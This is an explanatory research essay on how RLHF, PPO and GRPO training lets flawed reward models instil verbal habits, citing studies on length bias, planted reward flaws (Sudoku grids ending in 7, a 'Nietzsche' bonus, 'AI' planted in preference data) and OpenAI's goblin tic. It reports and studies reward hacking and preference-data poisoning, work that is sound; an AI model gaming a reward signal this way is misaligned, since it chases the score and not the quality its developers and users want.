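Suppose eight answers to an easy question are equally good, but one contains a word worth 0.1 points. The average score is 0.0125 points above that of the other seven, and the standard deviation is 0.033. The answer with the word gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the word were worth 0.001 points, or 1.14, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the credit. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, only the sign of the difference between the two scores is left.

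The effect disappears when the answers differ in other ways. If differences in quality give their scores a standard deviation of 1, a credit of 0.1 adds only about 0.1 to the advantage. The danger is therefore greatest on prompts where the reward model gives the answers nearly equal scores, which may include easy questions and those where the policy has become repetitive. PPO whitens across a whole batch of prompts, so small score differences on one prompt would not normally be magnified this much.

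Much of the discussion of this division concerns tasks with right and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that the division weights an improvement on a prompt with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which favours very easy and very hard prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a group that splits seven to one as its example and calls the standard deviation tiny. It is 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split, so the division magnifies differences in score about 1.5 times as much as it would for an even split. That is the smallest nonzero standard deviation possible for eight right-or-wrong scores. Scores from a learned reward model have no such lower limit and can differ by a thousandth of a point, so the magnification can be enormous.

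In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the division with a Bradley-Terry reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight answers per prompt. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects for length, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the margins of error overlap slightly. On mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

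Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing noise, since dividing by a small spread turns meaningless differences into large advantages. They didn't count words, and GPT-4o judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the division creates magic words. It does support the argument's claim that tiny differences in a learned score can drive training. A small credit for a word pushes the same way every time, unlike random differences, which change direction from prompt to prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division.

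### Length, the best-measured natural example

Researchers seem to have studied length under PPO in more detail than any naturally occurring magic word. *A Long Way to Go*, published by Singhal, Xu and colleagues in October 2023, examined how much of PPO's improvement came just from longer answers. Like a magic word, length is a surface feature that reward models credit. Every sampled answer has a length, so PPO always has some variation to work with.

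Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, labelled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful. The standard PPO runs used a β of 0.04. To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward-model score rose within each bin.

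| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
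| Win rate over SFT: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the training pairs, yet PPO more than doubled the length of answers, and nearly all of the gain in score came with the added length. Only 2% of the gain remained at equal length, but this figure is less reliable because the answers before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length, so few bins allowed a fair comparison. With a β of 0.12, which kept the lengths closer together, 15.1% of the gain remained, still a small share. Stack shows less dependence on length, perhaps because its answers were already near the maximum length when PPO began.

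The higher β, which strengthens the KL penalty, cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120. On Stack the average only fell from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it rose slightly. The resulting policy lost to standard PPO more often than it won on all three datasets.

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. As the table shows, the win rates over SFT were almost the same as with the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers did much worse on WebGPT and RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Training for length must therefore have improved something else as well.

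Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Padding and repetition are unlikely under the reference model, so the least penalized way to write more is to add description or detail. When they removed the penalty, the answers got longer and the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%. If so, some of the extra length was useful, and only the excess looks like hacking. On WebGPT, length-only training reached a 56% win rate with 118-token answers, while training on the reward model reached 58% with 230-token answers.

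Earlier researchers had largely dismissed longer answers as an artefact of PPO, but Singhal and colleagues traced them mainly to the reward models. Later work has found contributions from the training code too, which can lengthen answers even if the reward model doesn't favour longer ones. Huang and colleagues warn against padding short examples with the end-of-text token, because code that ignores padding will then ignore that token everywhere, and the model may never learn to stop. *What Broke & Why* describes a bias in GRPO's original loss, which averages over the tokens of each answer. A wrong answer of 400 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty per token that one of 100 tokens does, so a policy can reduce the penalty on each token by making its wrong answers longer.

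The reward models themselves still contribute, however. Huang and colleagues found that their PPO models' win rates rose with summary length, and Lamparth and colleagues still cite the link between length and reward as a recurring spurious correlation under both DPO and RLHF. When they added a length penalty to GRPO, the answers became shorter but the policy became overconfident.

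## What happens when the flaw is planted and therefore known?

Singhal and colleagues could measure how much PPO lengthened answers, but they couldn't establish exactly how much of the extra length was useful. Natural examples all have this problem, because nobody knows the true reward of a deployed chatbot's answers. That makes it hard to prove that a reward model overrates a word. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a pattern for the reward model to overrate, training a policy on that reward and counting how often the pattern appears. If a program can check the task, they also know the true reward of every output.

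### Sudoku grids that end in 7

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration using Sudoku in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. Their policy receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid, row by row, and must write the rest of the 81. A grid is valid if no row, column or 3×3 block repeats a number.

The reward data consisted of 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. They made up 0.05% of the data and represented a systematic human error, such as raters misjudging every text on a rare topic. A small neural network learned to estimate the probability that a grid is valid, and this estimate was the reward.

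The network was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids. But when Pang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 complete invalid grids ending in 7, it classified all of them as valid. It still rejected grids that ended in 7 but were too short.

The policy, a tiny model with 43,000 parameters, first learned by imitating the grids labelled valid, of which one in 1,000 ended in 7. After this stage, 74.7% of the grids it produced were valid. Pang and colleagues then trained it using REINFORCE with a KL penalty. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that, like PPO, makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but it lacks PPO's clipping. Soon about 85% of outputs ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, while the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout training.

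The 0.05% error rate makes the reward model look more fragile than it is. Every grid ending in 7 was labeled "valid", so the data contained no counterexamples, and grids with other endings couldn't show how a final 7 should affect the reward. In an ordinary dataset of the same size, about a ninth of the grids would end in 7, and 500 errors among those 111,000 or so would barely change the odds that a grid ending in 7 was labeled valid. A few wrong labels are most dangerous when the pattern they share is otherwise absent from the data, as a rare word might be.

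Wrong labels are one of three sources of error that Pang and colleagues reproduced with Sudoku:

| Source of error | Reward data | Accuracy on held-out grids | Valid grids during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 500 of 1,000,000 grids mislabelled, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Naturally occurring correlation | 99.9% of invalid grids repeat a number among the last nine | 99.9% | about 7% (first 1,500 steps) |
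| Shift between training data and policy outputs | every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

In the experiment on natural correlation, all the labels were correct. The invalid grids were random, so a network could identify nearly all of them by checking for a repeated number among the last nine. During reinforcement learning, 92.8% of the outputs without such a repetition were invalid, yet their average reward was 0.983. Valid grids averaged 0.999, so solving the puzzle added only 0.016. Avoiding a repetition is a real requirement of Sudoku and deserves some reward, much as "for example" does when an example follows, but the network assigned almost all the reward to it.

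In the experiment on shift, the network misclassified one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. It had never encountered other endings, so nothing in its training determined how it should score them.

Pang and colleagues found similar gaps with real text. They trained a summariser to write summaries faithful to a set of news articles, using a classifier whose shortest training example was seven tokens long. More than 90% of the resulting summaries had at most two tokens. They also trained a German-English translation model on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. It scored 65.5 on the test set, against 63.9 for imitation alone, but its translations of very long passages became increasingly repetitive. BLEURT's training data contained very few repetitive translations, and it scored them about the same as others (42.7 against 42.3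 on these passages). A reward model can therefore allow a flaw by failing to penalise it.

Pang and colleagues compared their Sudoku policies with imitation learning and report no reinforcement learning run with a sound reward, so the wrong labels may not account for the whole fall in valid grids. Policies in the other two experiments also produced few valid grids, even though those experiments had no wrong labels. The rise in final 7s from about 0.1% to 85% is much harder to explain without the wrong labels.

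### Translations full of "conduct"

Pang and colleagues also found magic words they hadn't planted. They used a collection of Chinese-English translations in which experts had marked up to five errors per translation. They trained a scorer on these marks to predict whether each token was free of error, and used its prediction as the reward for that token. They then trained a translation model with a β of 0.1.

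In one run, the share of translations containing an ellipsis ("...") rose to more than three quarters, and the scorer gave the ellipsis a reward close to 1. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses in the data as free of error. The translations got worse on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Training by imitation alone had reached 23.1, and no reinforcement learning run exceeded 21.0.

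In another run, with a newly trained scorer, the favoured word was "conduct". It made up 0.01% of the tokens in the data, and about 95% of its occurrences had the label "no error". Where the reference translation reported evidence of Zika transmission in 66 countries, the model wrote that the countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third run, "in accordance with" began to appear often.

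The label shares are weak evidence by themselves. Experts marked at most five errors per translation, so most tokens were probably free of error, and 95% may be no higher than average. Summing the reward over tokens could also have contributed. Each additional token scored as safe raises the total, so a policy can gain from harmless-looking filler even if no particular word is overrated. Scoring each token also links words to reward more directly than in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model gives one score to the whole answer.

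Pang and colleagues hypothesise that suppressing particular tokens would not solve the problem, because the model could start using others or find spurious features that are harder to recognise. The three runs are consistent with this, since the same data produced three different habits. But they were separate runs, and nobody tested the hypothesis by banning a favoured token, such as the ellipsis, and continuing to train against the same scorer to see whether "conduct" or something else would replace it.

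### A bonus for "Nietzsche"

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a post on an online forum, describes an even simpler planted flaw. Its author used PPO to train GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to continue the phrase "Of the existential philosophers,". A classifier scored the sentiment of each continuation from about −0.5 (very negative) to 0.5 (very positive). This score was the reward unless the continuation contained "Nietzsche", in which case the reward was 1.0.

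The author trained 50 models with ordinary PPO and 50 with a modified version. "Nietzsche" appeared in 85% of the ordinary models' outputs and 26% of the modified models'. The prompt makes the name more likely, and the post gives no rate for GPT-2 before training, so we can't tell how much of the 85% is due to PPO. But the ordinary models' rewards rose well above 0.5, which is only possible with the bonus word.

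The bonus was part of the reward function from the start, so the experiment shows only how PPO responds to a flaw, not how a reward model learns one. The two groups were practically equal in true reward, which was the sentiment score without the bonus, with a difference of −0.002 ± 0.025. The ordinary agents had acquired a pointless habit without any measured loss compared with the modified ones. The author acknowledges that a human reader might well have minded the repetition. The author considered penalising it only after the results were in, and decided against rerunning the experiment because the penalty's effect was already predictable.

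The modified PPO is designed to detect shortcuts during training. At each position in the text, it looks up the *greedy token*, the one to which the policy currently assigns the highest probability, whether or not the policy samples it. It estimates this token's advantage as the critic's prediction with the token added minus the prediction without it. PPO normally also uses later rewards and predictions to calculate an advantage. If the greedy token is much better than the sampled token, the algorithm makes the greedy token less likely. The reasoning is that good writing depends on many words together, so a large gain from a single token probably comes from a flaw in the reward.

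The update is $a$ times the ordinary PPO gradient plus $b$ times the gradient for the greedy token, where

$$a = (1 - \eta)(1 + \sigma) + \eta(1 - \sigma)^{10}$$

$$b = -(1 - \eta)\,\sigma - \eta\big[1 - (1 - \sigma)^{10}\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability of the greedy token, and $\sigma$ is the amount by which its advantage exceeds the sampled token's, in standard deviations. (This $\sigma$ is not the logistic function.) If there is no excess, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, which is ordinary PPO. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $\eta$ at 0.1, $a$ is 1.35 and $b$ is −0.55. With the same excess but $\eta$ at 0.9, $a$ falls to 0.15 and $b$ to −0.95, so the algorithm mostly unlearns the token. The intervention is therefore strongest when a suspicious token is already dominant.

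The modified agents' rewards stayed below 0.5 for most of training but passed it near the end. The method may therefore have only delayed the habit, and finding out would require a longer run. The method also took roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as long to run as ordinary PPO in the author's timing tests.

Readers of the post questioned the choice of test. One noted that the algorithm penalises one token at a time and that the experiment has exactly one token to avoid. That reader suggested using two reward models, one as the proxy and the other as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues did. In the method's favour, the author had tuned its settings on a different prompt and bonus word.

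The size of the bonus is probably a more serious limitation. With a weak KL penalty, the policy can still learn to use a word habitually for a much smaller bonus. Such a word is only slightly better than its alternatives at any given position, and the modified PPO is designed to encourage slightly better tokens. It could therefore stop the policy from exploiting a large, obvious bonus like the one for "Nietzsche" but still let it exploit the small, steady bonuses that a learned reward model is more likely to give.

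### Paying for every occurrence

In the main experiment, one "Nietzsche" was enough to earn the full bonus. Another version of the reward rose by 1.0 each time the word appeared, with no upper limit, and agents trained on it wrote the word incessantly. Whether a magic word appears once per answer or many times may therefore depend on how the reward model scores repetition. With a learned reward model, developers would have to test this by scoring answers that contain the word once, twice and many times.

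The author used these agents to test whether reward hacking leaves a trace in the network's weights. The author expected a hacking policy to lose much of its reward after small changes to the weights, because it depends on a narrow trick, and an honest policy to lose less. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* calls the first kind of solution "sharp". To measure sharpness, the author calculated the direction in which the training objective curves most steeply (the top eigenvector of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives), shifted the weights along it by various amounts and recorded the objective each time. The author compared agents trained with the unlimited bonus to agents trained on sentiment alone, with ten runs of ordinary RLHF for each reward.

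The two groups looked similar for small shifts. For larger shifts, the objective formed something like a mountain around the hacking agents and small hills around the honest ones. The difference was starker when the author changed only the last layer, which produces the word probabilities. The objective then barely moved for the honest agents but dropped sharply on one side for the hacking agents.

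It isn't clear that hacking itself caused the cliff. One reward had no upper limit and the other stayed between about −0.5 and 0.5, so losing the bonus word could reduce the reward far more than losing a cheerful tone. A large reward for something legitimate might produce the same cliff. The author presents the link as a possibility for further study. A fairer comparison would give the honest and hacking agents rewards of equal size.

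### "AI" in a clean model

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted the word "AI" in preference data, using newer models. A specially trained language model that tended to mention "AI" in good answers and omit it from bad ones wrote the answers for the dataset. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

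When GPT-4.1 compared two similar answers, one with "AI" and one without, it chose the one without in 79.4% of cases. Answers containing "AI" won overall because they were better in other ways, as with "notably" in the invented example. A reward model with no other information about the answers would add ln(41.21/0.12), or about 5.8 points, for "AI". One that could also recognise quality should add less.

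Hahm and colleagues next tested whether such data would affect a policy in which "AI" had no connection with quality. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 ordinary conversations to make two "clean" models. As a check, they used an independent reward model to select the best of N answers from each clean model. Raising N from 4 to 16 made "AI" slightly less common in the selected answers, so the word wasn't a sign of quality in either model. They then trained reward models on the planted data and ran PPO.

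| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing "AI" before PPO | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Answers containing "AI" at the checkpoint with the highest win rate | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| Correlation between the word's frequency and the win rate during PPO | 0.943 | 0.663 |

The win rate comes from GPT-4.1's comparisons of answers before and after training. The result for Qwen is convincing, but the one for Llama is borderline. If each percentage comes from 500 prompts, as in the paper's main experiments, Llama's four-point increase has a margin of error of about four points. The counts also include answers in which "AI" is appropriate.

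These increases are tiny compared with the rise in final 7s, even though the planted correlation was very strong. The runs were probably far from the optimum. Hahm and colleagues list a β of 0.001 for PPO, and with a penalty that weak, a credit of about a thousandth of a point would be enough to produce the whole increase for Qwen through the factor $e^{w/\beta}$. Any sizeable credit would eventually put the word in nearly every answer. The table shows the checkpoints with the highest win rate. A developer could sensibly choose a model for release the same way, and would then have released one whose habit was still growing or had barely begun.

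Hahm and colleagues also varied the amount of planted data, using datasets in which 0%, 3% or 5% of pairs had "AI" in the preferred answer only. The rest were ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to select answers by best-of-N, without PPO. At 5%, "AI" appeared clearly more often in the selected answers, and the increase was comparable to that with the original planted dataset.

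Five percent is not a reliable safety threshold. The researchers tried only three values, and in the Bradley-Terry calculation the credit rises smoothly as the number of planted pairs increases. The danger also depends on how often the word already appears in the ordinary pairs. For the final 7, which had no counterexamples, 0.05% was enough. For a common word that appears about equally often in preferred and rejected responses elsewhere, even 5% might have little effect.

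### From small experiments to production models

Planted patterns are useful because they can be arbitrary. A final 7 doesn't make an invalid grid better, and almost none of the example grids had one, so neither human preference nor imitation can explain why the policy learned to produce it. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a flaw in the reward can cause a verbal habit. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in production, or how large the effect is.

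One reason is that the planted flaws were far stronger than the imbalances researchers have measured in real data. When only one answer in a pair contained "AI", that answer won 99.7% of the time. In the Skywork data, when only one answer contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time. The "Nietzsche" bonus was at least 0.5 points above anything sentiment alone could earn, or half the full range of the sentiment score.

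The effect of model size is harder to predict. A large reward model may recognise quality directly and rely less on a word, whereas the Sudoku scorer had only four small layers. But Pang and colleagues cite experiments with games and simulations of traffic and disease control in which more capable agents were better at exploiting a faulty reward and earned a lower true reward. In production, both the reward model and the model being trained are more capable, and these experiments can't determine which effect is larger.

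Pang and colleagues set out to show that the problem exists, and leave open how easily it arises in practice. Hahm and colleagues also leave open whether the effect they engineered emerges naturally in standard training.

Developers also read their models' outputs, and they would surely notice a chatbot that put "Nietzsche" in 85% of its answers. They might well miss a common word that went from 10% to 21% of answers, especially if the answers were improving at the same time. So the Qwen result is probably a better guide to what a magic word would look like in production than the more dramatic results.

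## Why does the word spread to answers where it does not belong?

Rewarding a word can be right in some answers, as it is for a playful metaphor when the user has asked for playfulness. The policy may also come to use the word where it does not belong, for any of three reasons. First, the reward model may favor the word in any context because its training data contained few misplaced uses. Second, the policy may learn the word on prompts where it is rewarded and carry it over to others, since the same weights produce all its answers. Third, developers may train a later model on answers in which the word is already too common.

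### Few misplaced uses in the preference data

In the earlier example, "notably" earned 1.14 points from 588 wins and 188 losses. Suppose raters also saw 20 pairs in which one answer used the word where it made no sense, and they rejected that answer every time. A reward model that detects only whether the word is present would lower the word's score to ln(588/208), or 1.04 points, and would still add those points to an answer that misplaced it. A better model could learn a separate, negative score for misplaced uses, but it would have to learn to recognise them from only 20 of about 10,000 pairs.

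Such pairs are likely to be rare because people, and the models that imitate them, mostly use words where they fit. Reinforcement learning can then produce misuses that were absent from the data, much as the Sudoku policy produced grids with endings that were absent from its scorer's training data.

Overuse is even harder to detect, because a reward model scores one answer at a time. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. A rater who sees one such answer may reasonably like it, and the reward model gets no information about how often the same user has already seen the word that week.

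Language models that act as judges also tend to stick to their usual preferences when the task calls for something else. *Omni-Reward* (2025) first recorded which answers two models preferred without instructions, then gave them explicit criteria. GPT-4o-mini was 26.32% less accurate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18.50% less accurate, when the criteria favoured the answer the model had not originally chosen. Some of this drop may reflect difficulty, since the comparisons a judge gets wrong without criteria probably include the hardest ones.

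*RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models more directly. It takes four answers in different styles and has a language model write a prompt to suit each. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always favours one style must fail on some of these prompts.

### "You are valid, valued, and cared for"

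An early case comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a language model, which compared two answers according to a written principle. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

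After too much training, the policy could become overly harsh, or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts, which are written to provoke harmful replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no and explained why. It then told the questioner, who had not asked for comfort, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

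A reward model that rewards reassurance in any context would explain the spread. One of the principles favoured the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, and a kind sentence could easily win such a comparison. That sentence may also be what a distressed user needs. If few comparisons penalised irrelevant reassurance, little in the training data would have taught the reward model to distinguish it from the relevant kind. Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The habit could also have spread through the policy's weights, but the reward model alone could account for the stock phrases, since they appeared on the same broad kind of prompt that the harmlessness comparisons covered.

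Bai and colleagues report several changes that seemed to help, judging by the quality and variety of the answers. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used 16 principles instead of one. They also limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, because the judging model's labels came out close to 0% or 100% when it reasoned in writing before choosing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 0.41 points best fits a 60% label, while a difference of 4.6 best fits a 99% label. The limit therefore leaves much less room for any one feature to add a large amount to the score.

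### The wedding parties

An older anecdote shows the same kind of reward failure in a purer form. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) retells it from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, with the caveat that it was "something like this". While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model's continuations ended up describing a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

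The model usually moved to a wedding through a reasonable transition, but in at least one case it inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano recalled that the team had only tested prompts from a fiction dataset, so "whatever the prompt" refers only to prompts from that dataset.

A sentiment scorer does not measure whether a wedding suits the story. If it scores weddings higher than other happy events, a wedding is the highest-scoring ending for a war story as well as for a romance. The anecdote is therefore an example of a reward that ignores context. The policy could learn to add weddings everywhere without carrying the habit over from one prompt to another, because a wedding gets the same reward in every story. The anecdote is weak evidence because it is second-hand and comes without data or training details.

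### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented public case is harder to explain this way, because the reward that favoured the word applied only to some answers. OpenAI published its account of the case on April 29, 2026, after users found an instruction against mentioning goblins in its coding tool, Codex.

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

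A bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that most mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

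Some of that difference could come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI's next comparison avoids this problem. Its researchers used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

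This is good evidence that the reward favoured answers with goblins in them, but weaker evidence that it favoured the word itself. Answers with a goblin metaphor are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. One way to separate the two effects would be to score the same answer with "little goblin" and then with "little nuisance" in its place. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or the size of the advantage.

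A small advantage in reward could have been enough to make the word spread. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored every answer with two judges and split the reward into their average and their disagreement. The disagreement made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. When the researchers removed it, the policy still learned the required format but no longer picked up the judge's preference in either of the two set-ups they tested.

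### One set of weights for every prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward can't directly explain the goblins in answers without that prompt, even if it credits goblins in any context. To see whether the style was transferring, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it.

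A toy model shows how the word can spread. Let the log-odds of the word be $a$ under an ordinary prompt and $a + b$ under the Nerdy one. Rewarding the word only under the Nerdy prompt raises $a$ and $b$ equally, because the log-odds there are their sum. If the word goes from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, its odds there quadruple, and half of the increase in log-odds comes from $a$. The odds under ordinary prompts therefore double, so a word found in 0.1% of ordinary answers rises to about 0.2%, even though it was never rewarded there. The two rates would grow by the same proportion only if nearly all the learning changed $a$. A real network isn't divided this neatly, but it uses most of its weights for both kinds of prompt.

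The KL penalty would hardly limit the spread. Increasing the share of answers that contain the word from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.0004 nats of divergence, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.00004 points. If the word has no effect on the reward for ordinary prompts, the reward wouldn't reduce its use either, because answers with and without the word would have the same advantage on average.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested carry-over in a network small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. Their analysis starts from a known formula for how plain gradient training changes the log-probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

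$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\Big[r(x', y'),\; K\big((x, y), (x', y')\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all $N$ training prompts $x'$, including $x$ itself. $K$ measures how much more likely $y$ becomes at $x$ when a change in the weights makes $y'$ more likely at $x'$. The covariance is positive when the answers $y'$ with higher $K$ are also the ones with above-average rewards. If every prompt had its own separate weights, $K$ would be zero between different prompts, and training on one prompt could not affect the answers to another.

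Carry-over can also suppress a habit. Suppose a checking program gives each answer 1 or 0, and the policy earns 1 on a share $V$ of its answers at every prompt. Compared with that average, a particular wrong answer has an advantage of $1 - V$ on prompts where the program accepts it and $-V$ where the program rejects it. If a share $u$ of the policy's uses of this answer falls on prompts that accept it, the average push is

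$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V$$

When $V$ is 0.6, training makes a wrong answer more likely if it is accepted in 90% of its uses and less likely if it is accepted in 25%. The full version also weights each prompt by its $K$. As training raises $V$, carry-over that once made a wrong answer more likely can begin to make it less likely.

The experiment used 64 problems, each multiplying two single-digit numbers. For each problem, the program accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. In one condition, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in another, all 64 shared the same one. Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. The table gives the average change in that share, in percentage points, with Adam (a standard training optimiser) at two learning rates and with GRPO.

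| Training | A different wrong answer for each problem | The same wrong answer for all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO | −10.3 | +66.3 |

Li, Pandey and Chen then gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer made a difference. Even when all 64 accepted it, the share of wrong answers fell by 9 points. This is strong evidence that the shared weights caused the pattern in this setting. The sizes of the changes are less reliable, because the +2.8 is within its margin of error, and at still higher learning rates under Adam even wrong answers accepted on a single problem became more common.

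The network had only about 100,000 parameters, its answers were two digits long, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training. Applying the result to words in a chatbot's answers is therefore an inference. Still, it seems especially relevant that when an answer is penalised on a prompt, training lowers its probability only in proportion to how often the policy writes it there. Ordinary ChatGPT answers used "goblin" far less often than Nerdy ones, so even if the reward had penalised misplaced uses of the word, there would have been few to penalise at first.

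Researchers have found similar leaks with supervised fine-tuning when they tried to confine a behaviour to one prompt. Inoculation prompting trains a model on bad behaviour under a special system prompt, in the hope that it will appear only under that prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the special prompts with an invented quarantine token. Replacing the token with English synonyms, or negating the prompt, often still brought out the bad behaviour, though the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the trained trait also appeared to some extent with no system prompt. On a programming task, the amount of leakage varied about threefold depending on which invented word marked the prompt.

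These experiments concern broad traits such as recklessness, and none measured a verbal tic. But they make it plausible that a prompt resembling Nerdy could bring out a habit learned under Nerdy. OpenAI hints at this when it observes that Codex is "quite nerdy".

### When answers become training data

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
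2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers the policy writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The next model becomes even more inclined to produce the tic.

Training a model on its own answers doesn't by itself make a tic more common, because a model that perfectly imitates a random sample of its answers uses each word as often as before. Something else has to change between writing the answers and training on them.

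Selection may spread the word. If developers keep the highest-scoring answers, and the scorer gives higher scores to answers that mention goblins, the kept answers will mention goblins more often than the policy's usual answers. If a model fine-tuned on these answers then becomes the reference model for the next round of reinforcement learning, the KL penalty no longer counteracts the earlier increase.

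The other possibility is that a model is trained on the answers without their system prompts. Suppose developers collected ChatGPT's responses in their natural proportions, with 2.5% from Nerdy, and removed the system prompts. A model trained to imitate these responses would learn to mention goblins under ordinary prompts at ChatGPT's overall average rate, about 2.9 times the rate outside Nerdy, even if this stage of training didn't reward goblins. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did anything like this.

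Imitating selected answers can apparently produce stock responses without reinforcement learning. Most of janus's post is about text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family that gave nearly identical replies to odd questions. When asked "Are bugs real?", it usually replied that there was no one answer. The post originally blamed RLHF, but janus later added a correction because several credible sources had said that OpenAI hadn't trained the model that way. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, and the problem was worse than in models trained with RLHF.

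Reused answers can also affect the next reward model if developers include them in preference data or build the reward model from a language model that already overuses the word. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from the language model they were built from, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The preference was statistically significant, but the study didn't trace it to particular words, so it could reflect a preference for a phrase shared with the base model or for something else in the answers.

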